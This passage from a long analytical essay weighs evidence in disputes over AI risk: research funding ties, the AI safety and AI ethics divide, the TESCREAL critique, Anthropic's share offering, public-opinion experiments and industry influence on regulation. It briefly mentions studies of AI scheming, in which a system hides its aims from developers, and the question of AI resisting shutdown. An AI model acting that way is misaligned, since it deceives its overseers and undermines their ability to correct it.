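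They have a reasonable excuse, since even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper and AI changes a lot in that time. But mistakes take longer to find when only friends check the work. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who worry about studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers. The team compares these studies to work on ape language 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. Someone who has spent ten years worrying about deceptive machines may see deception in an ambiguous result even without a commercial interest in finding it.

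The community doesn't agree on everything, however. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about what would go wrong, what would help and what mistakes the field had made. The experts disagreed more than an outsider might expect. The interviewer had asked them to give their own views rather than defer to other people's, which may have brought out differences they would normally keep quiet about.

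### The gap between safety and ethics researchers

Present-harms critics mostly belong to a different research field, usually called AI ethics. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) traces this field to work on biased algorithms, critical theory and the social study of science. Alignment researchers draw on control theory, and many of them joined the field to prevent human extinction. The paper finds it odd that ethics researchers believe developers can do something about social problems, which are harder than technical ones, while alignment researchers doubt that developers will solve the technical problems within their power to address. This may partly explain why Gebru asks companies to take responsibility for their products while Yudkowsky asks them to stop.

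*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both.

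Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. Random mixing between two groups of about equal size would give about 50%. Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but their method exaggerates the separation. They classified authors by the terms in their papers, and any two co-authors share at least one paper, so co-authors tend to fall into the same category even if they don't choose each other by field. Also, 51% of the authors in the analysis had used both kinds of terms, which would be surprising if the fields were isolated from each other.

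Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect the two fields is weaker still. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 86.4%, so nearly all of this dependence would exist without any divide. A better sign of a real gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% with random labels.

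The true separation could be larger than the study suggests, because the study covers only conference papers and so misses people who publish only on LessWrong. If few people do both kinds of work, hiring another safety researcher seldom takes someone away from studying bias, which counts against the distraction claim. But the fields could still compete for grants and lawmakers' time, and co-authorship data can't measure that competition.

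### One ancestry for both camps

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that safety advocates and optimists are much closer than either group would like to admit. They trace both groups to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and to create or become new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence in the fairly near future. Rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky, try to reason and decide better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists think that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.

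In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises how Gebru and Torres built their case from the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Their history begins with Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres connect the rest of the bundle to it. They also find that the groups share many members, a preoccupation with IQ and a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom. They list Altman, Musk and Andreessen among the bundle's rich supporters.

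Torres still regards the divisions between the camps as "ultimately familial", even after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, according to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's own institute, quotes Torres comparing effective altruism with effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Gebru and Torres also argue, in a charge similar to the weak-rules claim, that presenting the race to build AGI as a safety project lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they sell unsafe products and gather power.

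Some of this is hard to deny. Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", as Torres (2023) pointed out in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Even a hostile critic, Brennan, agrees in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions that most people would find strange. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very odd, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing until one tries to explain elections to a medieval peasant.

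Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can fear advanced AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Lumping the groups together also hides what they are arguing about. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Knowing that both men like the idea of space travel doesn't help a lawmaker choose between those policies. By Brennan's account, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

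Critics who use the eugenic ancestry to dismiss a forecast seem to be relying on guilt by association. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and people don't reject it because of him. Gebru and Torres have a stronger point about the present, since they also quote discriminatory statements by current figures. Those statements are a good reason to examine whose interests these people's companies serve, but they aren't evidence about whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

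Their method also can't show how far the ideas have spread, because they studied leaders and donors. Fear of extinction extends beyond the bundle. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines were as worried as respondents in general, and few of them can have got that worry from transhumanist mailing lists. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, because whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years. Koçak and colleagues likewise found far more disagreement about causes and forecasts than about values in their study of podcast interviews.

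### Grants and jobs

Safety advocates share funders as well as ideas. Transformer reports that American government agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations rely on donors who fear what advanced AI might do, often with strong ties to effective altruism. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By Transformer's count, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which Transformer disclosed in an article criticising the field that Coefficient funds. The criticism suggests that Transformer is independent of its funder, though a single article is weak evidence.

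Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who founded Coefficient with his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), a spokesperson said that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The transfer addresses the suspicion that they fund safety campaigns to get richer, but the non-profit's causes still gain when Anthropic's shares rise. The couple haven't disclosed which non-profit it is, so outsiders can't easily find out what those causes are.

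People as well as money move between these organisations. A founder and several researchers at METR, the model-testing group, came from frontier developers, and METR has also hired former Coefficient staff. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. When Transformer wrote about these connections, Christiano was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

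These ties create an opportunity for favours. A METR evaluator who finds a serious fault in a company's model may be criticising former colleagues or a future employer. But people who have built frontier models are also among the best qualified to test them, and a rule against hiring them would leave testing to people who know less. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

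Some testimony suggests that companies influence which problems researchers work on. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, "misguided". He attributed its popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, Anthropic influences the field's agenda through more than the strength of its arguments. But his own organisation organised a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026, so dependence hasn't stopped everyone in the movement from criticising the company.

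Donors can change the average opinion in a field without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 50 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another 50 put it at 1%, for an average of 10.5%. A worried donor gives grants to 20 of the worried researchers and two of the others. The average among grant-holders is then about 18%, and all of them are sincere. Someone who hears only from grant-holders will overestimate how worried researchers are. This concern is better supported than bribery because it only requires donors to prefer funding people they agree with.

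Inside the companies, staff seem to face pressure to play down AI's risks. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff comb through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affects which projects people are willing to start. A former researcher there described "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. This counts against the simplest version of the publicity claim, that companies want as much fear as possible because fear sells. Transformer nevertheless accuses company leaders of exploiting the danger by presenting themselves as the good developers who have to build the technology first. Both accounts could be true, because a general warning about AI makes its maker sound important, whereas a paper on a specific fault in ChatGPT may lose customers.

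A fair test of the dependence claim would compare people with and without company ties. Amodei, who runs an AI company, wants an agency that could block dangerous releases. Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, long before Anthropic could fund anyone, wants an indefinite halt. The person with the larger stake in the industry wants the milder rule, as the claim predicts. But someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI is unlikely to start a company that builds it, so the two men's views could have shaped their stakes in the industry. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they took a job, a grant or shares.

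### Investors and chipmakers

The optimists' interests are easier to identify. Andreessen's firm makes money if the companies it backs can grow quickly. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which companies train their models. A long slowdown in AI development would hurt both businesses, so both men have reason to oppose one whether or not AI is dangerous. Their reassurances are therefore no stronger as evidence than self-serving warnings.

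Safety groups can gain from alarm as well as from restraint, but investors' opinions usually match their financial interests. The optimists' financial ties are therefore a simpler explanation of what they say, though not necessarily the correct one. Andreessen may have invested in technology because he already believed in it, and safety researchers may have chosen their jobs because they were already afraid.

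The selection effect in the grant example also applies here. Venture investors prefer founders who expect their products to do well, and people who dread AI seldom apply for the money. The UCL survey found that researchers in firms were somewhat more likely than others to think the public worries too much. This could be because companies attract less worried researchers or because working for a company makes researchers less worried.

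Owning part of an AI company doesn't determine which camp a person joins. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, notes that Anthropic's largest private investors reportedly include prominent venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These investors gain when the share price rises, as do the effective altruists on Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's leaders run the same business but also differ in public, as Altman's warnings and Brockman's political donations show.

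### Anthropic's share offering

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AsiaOne reports that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires, and the company matches their gifts of shares with its own shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this charity had already appeared as an expense in the figures shown to prospective investors.

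Shultz considers it bad news that so many of the newly rich are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. For the dependence claim, the donors' philosophy matters less than the source of their money. If the co-founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety, that would be $1.12 billion, more than five times the funding Transformer counted from Coefficient since January 2024. Safety groups that took it would owe much of their income to the success of one frontier developer.

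The pledge reduces the founders' personal interest in Anthropic's share price but passes that interest on to the charities. At the offering price, the founders' equity is worth $140 billion, of which they would keep $28 billion. A strict new law that cut the price by 10% would cost them $2.8 billion and their chosen causes $11.2 billion. A safety group expecting some of that money might hesitate to campaign for such a law, even if nobody at Anthropic mentioned it. A malaria charity could have the same financial interest in Anthropic, but the conflict matters more for a safety group because people rely on it to say whether Anthropic's models are safe.

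How much of the money will reach safety groups is uncertain. Donors also care about global health, animal welfare and extreme poverty, and AsiaOne quotes sceptics who doubt that the owners of technology fortunes give as readily as they promise. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Researchers could compare the public positions that safety groups take on particular laws before then with the positions the same groups take after the money arrives, and with those of groups that turn it down.

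## Experiments and polls on how the public takes the warnings

The distraction claim is that talk of extinction makes the public care less about bias and job losses, and the publicity claim is that it makes AI look like a better product. If either effect exists, experiments should be able to detect it.

### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction claim. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

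In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about harms AI causes now, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in content but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

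Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. With 69 hypotheses, a few will seem to be confirmed by chance, so they also applied a stricter standard that corrects for this. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines, with results that met the stricter standard in bold.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
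|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made people think it more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more accurate summary than their title.

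In June, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. Because existential harm means the end of humanity, some participants probably used the scale imprecisely.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. However, each experiment tested only the immediate effect of five headlines. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another. Legislators with time for only one AI bill, newspaper editors, and foundations with fixed budgets have to choose between them.

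### Newsrooms, legislatures and foundations

Few news articles about AI's harms mention existential risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the 16,312 that reported harms by type of risk. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and election manipulation, and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. An article could count in several categories.

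The period includes the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, so the warnings evidently didn't dominate the news. People who worry about AI's use of energy and water have more reason to feel overlooked, since environmental risks appeared in only 1.9% of the articles. But the researchers couldn't read roughly three quarters of the articles they had found because of paywalls and dead links, and the model's categories often differed from those of human coders. An average over almost three years also can't show whether coverage of bias fell in the months when coverage of extinction rose, as the distraction claim predicts.

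The same researchers made a second count with different categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classed 20.0% of the American articles on AI's harms as being about AI safety, failures and limitations. This category includes ordinary faults, such as chatbot safeguards that users can easily get around, so the figure does not necessarily show far more attention to catastrophe than the first count did. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about ordinary faults, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction.

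American state legislators have focused mostly on more immediate harms. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of the year. Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, were the most active subject, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws. Only Illinois was about to enact a safety law for frontier models, as California and New York had done in 2025. But interest in catastrophic risks from AI models is spreading. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists six states, including Tennessee and Utah, where legislators introduced bills about such risks.

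The pattern was similar a year earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers 210 bills that could affect private companies, from 42 states. Legislatures passed 20 of them, most often on health care, chatbots and protecting innovation.

Brennen reports the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, including in Colorado, where legislators cut back a law they had passed in 2024. This trend does fit the distraction claim, but federal pressure is a likelier cause. If concern about extinction had pushed discrimination off the agenda, one would expect a surge of laws about frontier models. Legislators turned instead to child safety, consumer protection and data centres. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but said that laws on child safety and data centres should be left to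 the states.

Donors favour the safety side by much more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and will spend $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is well above Transformer's count, perhaps because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. On the other side, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a pledge by ten foundations that averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone is expected to spend in 2026.

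This is a distraction only if present-harms groups would otherwise have received the money, and there is little sign that they would have. Coefficient's donors fear catastrophe and might have spent the money on pandemics instead. The ten foundations made their pledge more than two years after the Statement on AI Risk, so the warnings had not deterred them. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for Gebru's institute, DAIR, and for AI Now, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government. Tracing individual donors would give better evidence, by showing whether any switched from funding work on bias to funding work on extinction.

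### Which warnings move people

Some safety campaigners have concluded that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

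Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

All four researchers work in advocacy and communications, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want public pressure for regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about extinction look weak. But the result supports the campaign strategy they recommend, which gave them a reason to welcome it.

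The method also has limits. Forced choices rank messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Participants did not have to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy message can greatly lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health, where a line about AI as a therapist did badly. Still, the ranking agrees with Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also worried more about nearer harms.

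Search data are consistent with this too. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Two search phrases are a crude measure of public interest, but warnings that so few people followed up probably did not use up much of the public's attention.

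The four recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is almost the reverse of the distraction claim. Gebru and her colleagues might welcome the extra attention to present harms, but would have reason to ask whether it would last once the campaigners had the rules they wanted.

### Whether danger sells

The journal *Nature* made the publicity claim in a 2023 editorial, which argued that the spectre of all-powerful AI helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He thought it reckless for the editors to dismiss leading scientists and question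 their motives without comparable expertise on the other side. His reply gives a good reason to listen to a warning, but it doesn't answer the editorial's factual claim, because a warning that deserves attention could still attract investors.

The closest thing to an experimental test is a small part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). In that part, 97 people in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. The excerpts included a passage comparing AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

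Reading about the dangers gave participants a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But it did not seem to change their views on whether AI will replace human workers, a measure that included whether it will match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. The data were about seven times as likely if the reading had no effect on these views as if it had an effect. The articles therefore made AI look more harmful without making it look better at people's jobs, which is not the effect an advertiser would want.

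The test had no separate control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which makes that result less reliable than the one about AI's effect on society. The articles were about catastrophe, but the data were too weak to show whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI.

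The other 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the articles described the systems in human terms, such as by saying they think and make decisions, and half did not. Bender and other critics have argued that human terms mislead people about what AI can do. Hou and colleagues found that the wording made little or no difference to people's opinions, at least after one sitting.

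The publicity claim is about whether investors pay more and customers buy more. None of these experiments measured that, and an opinion about doctors is only a rough proxy for it. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how powerful they thought AI was. The result would be relevant, but their article doesn't give it.

The experiments also didn't vary who gave the warning or tell people who paid the speaker, and experiments that do either seem to be rare or nonexistent. Kestin and Soares studied a talk by a campaigner with a book to promote. The share of the audience who agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it. No comparable audience heard the same case from a company head or an independent academic. A better experiment would show investors the same warning, attributed at random to Altman or to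 a professor with no stake in the industry, and then ask what they would pay for OpenAI's shares. If the publicity claim is right, investors should offer more when the warning is attributed to Altman.

### Backing the rules and doubting the companies

The second half of *Nature*'s claim, that fear weakens the case for regulation, does not fit what the public says in surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk favoured regulation more. This is a correlation, and officials who deal with lobbyists may respond to fear differently from the public.

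The survey included an experiment on what kind of regulation people want. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The choices let Lundgren and Tallberg calculate how much each feature mattered.

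People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They chose rules written by governments only about 3 points more often than rules written by firms. Both gaps understate the preferences, because the two proposals in a pair matched on any given feature about 43% of the time. When the proposals differed on a feature, the figures imply that about 60% of people chose safety over innovation, and about 53% chose government over firms.

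The public's objection to self-regulation is therefore mild, and it isn't universal. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Even the less popular options got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. If companies are trying to satisfy the public with rules they write themselves, as the weak-rules claim holds, many people might accept those rules.

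Americans sound much more suspicious when a pollster asks about the companies' motives. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, shortly before the heads of the three leading developers all called for outside tests. Of those polled, 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, the same share supported independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. But 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15% thought the companies had both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure.

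At least 32% of adults supported disclosure but distrusted the companies' proposals, even if everyone who opposed disclosure was among the 43% who distrusted the proposals. People who distrust a company have more reason to want disclosure, independent review and a power to block releases, because these measures spare the public from having to take the company's word. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulation.

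The 89% figures probably overstate how firm this support is. The disclosure question had no "not sure" option and mentioned no downsides, such as slower progress or fewer competitors. When Verasight did let people say they were unsure, a third or more usually did. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% said the government should have the final say, 16% said the companies should, and 35% weren't sure.

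The poll also can't show whether Americans would support a particular bill. Its questions didn't cover who should choose the independent reviewers, how large a developer must be before the rules apply, or whether models already on sale should be exempt. Yandle thought bootleggers cared about such details, so a law could give 89% of Americans what they say they want and still favour OpenAI over its smaller rivals.

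## Interviews and document studies of industry influence

Companies have many chances to influence the details of safety rules. Researchers have looked for that influence by interviewing policy experts, coding news reports, counting the sources in public comments and reading what companies write to governments. They have mostly asked whether companies get rules that are too weak, although Ng and Andreessen accuse companies of wanting rules that are too strict for their rivals.

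### What policy experts fear

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about AI policy, mostly with experts in the United States. The interviewees came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They explained what they thought regulation should achieve, what companies want from it and how companies try to get it. Wei and colleagues used the broad definition of capture, which counts an outcome as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence.

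Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Their examples included self-regulation, exemptions for particular companies, and laws that place duties on the businesses using a model rather than its developer.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. A think-tank executive said AI companies weren't yet trying to build legal barriers because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. Anthropic's share offering shows this reason is out of date. An economist said such barriers don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", but this leaves out smaller developers with cheaper models.

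A former congressional staffer came closer to Ng's complaint about pulling up the ladder, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend money.

Most interviewees didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn against claiming too early that it has. They doubt the sincerity of accusers such as Andreessen and LeCun, and they cite a study of Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped to justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry.

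The interviewees named these methods of influence most often, according to Wei and colleagues:

| Method | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to share and what to withhold | 9 |
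| Status: relying on policymakers' respect for experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing journalists and what they publish | 7 |

These numbers show how many people thought a method was important, not how well it works. The interviewer also showed everyone a list of methods before asking which ones mattered, and this probably raised the numbers.

Some of the examples complicate the accusations against safety advocates. Interviewees said that executives who oppose regulation had told policymakers that the people who build AI understand it and therefore aren't afraid of it. These executives were playing down the danger, which is the opposite of what the publicity claim predicts. Critics who focus on AI's present harms can also have ties to AI companies. An AI ethics researcher recalled standing with a few strong critics of corporate influence at an ethics conference and asking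 how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

The interviews are better evidence of what companies were trying to do than of how often they succeeded. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through lists, web searches and referrals, and told them the purpose of the study. They don't list any start-up founders or investors among the interviewees, the people who complain most about barriers to entry. This may partly explain why so few interviewees mentioned such barriers. The interviews also took place before any American, British or EU authority was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. Gifts from supporters of RAND, a policy research organisation, paid for the work.

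### The argument that testing is too new

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use technical safety measures to influence the law, even if the measures also protect people. Their most detailed example, which illustrates agenda-setting, has four steps and involves testing models for dangerous abilities.

1. A developer publishes an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help with a cyberattack, the company will apply certain safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks of this kind.
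2. The developer presents the tests as rigorous. Anthropic has written that they provide "strong evidence" of a model's skill, and OpenAI has called its own "science-backed".
3. When a government considers binding rules, the developer emphasises how new the science is. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 response to a government consultation. In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Amodei wrote that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
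4. Companies help pay for more research on testing. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to a joint fund, and Meta gives grants to academics. The research makes the tests more credible, so the voluntary commitments look more adequate and a law looks less urgent.

The second and third steps can be consistent, because a company can reasonably rely on a test this year and still not want a law to require it for the next ten. Amodei's letter objected to laws that were too prescriptive and came too early, not to all laws, and he has since asked for an agency that could block the release of a model. His later position makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but Anthropic still had more freedom in the meantime. One way to tell a sincere argument for waiting from a stalling tactic is to ask the company what evidence would justify a law.

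Yew and Judge show that the practice could weaken regulation, but they don't identify a law that would have been stricter without it. They also don't claim that the tests are useless or that companies are lying about them. Their strongest evidence that the commitments may change little is Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its framework would not alter current uses of Claude, its AI model. But a framework meant for more dangerous future models might be worth having even if it doesn't affect today's product.

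Warnings of extinction play little part in their argument, which also covers encryption, artificial training data and open-source models. In 2021, for example, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final law contained an exemption. The exemption also helps academics and hobbyists, so it isn't clear that Google's request led to it or that it was bad for the public. The example does show that companies can ask for lighter rules in the name of openness as well as safety.

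Both researchers are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. Their criticism of the industry therefore comes partly from inside the safety field, which is some evidence against the dependence claim.

### Rivalry with China

Companies can also argue that regulation would let China win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government accepts some danger at home so that its companies can get ahead, and expects to make the rules later from a position of strength.

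Abiri, a professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, quotes companies' March 2025 responses to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted fewer obstacles to deploying AI quickly, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful system.

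Altman had recommended licences to Congress in 2023. By May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

These documents are good evidence of what the companies requested but weaker evidence of what they believed. The administration wanted a plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, so anyone hoping to persuade it had a reason to mention China. Abiri also chose quotations to illustrate an argument and did not count how many companies avoided the subject or asked for stricter rules.

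Fear of China can also be sincere, and it can lead to different policies. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that a pause in the United States would hand power to its adversaries. Someone who believes both claims will want to race and to regulate. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration, but Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown suggests that it doesn't always.

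The case for sacrificing regulation assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a few months gained by dropping a safety rule may soon be worth nothing. American companies are also competing against regulated rivals. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI, but it still requires companies to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments.

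The main question is how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI progress continues at an ordinary pace, Abiri is probably right that the advantage will disappear. If AI soon does most AI research, a small lead might grow very quickly, and a rule that caused a three-month delay could matter a great deal. People who expect this also tend to consider losing control of AI a serious danger, so it doesn't follow that they should want fewer rules.

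### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure a much wider range of industry behaviour. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From these meetings and earlier research, they drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political donations;
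- conflicts of interest, such as officials moving to companies they used to regulate;
- market influence, such as setting industry standards without outsiders;
- evasion of the law, such as ignoring it, misreading it or retaliating against whistleblowers;
- influence on research and public debate, such as funding academics, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its harms.

They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of articles about capture that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To select these, the team narrowed 24,629 web search results to Reuters articles with relevant titles, then took a sample.

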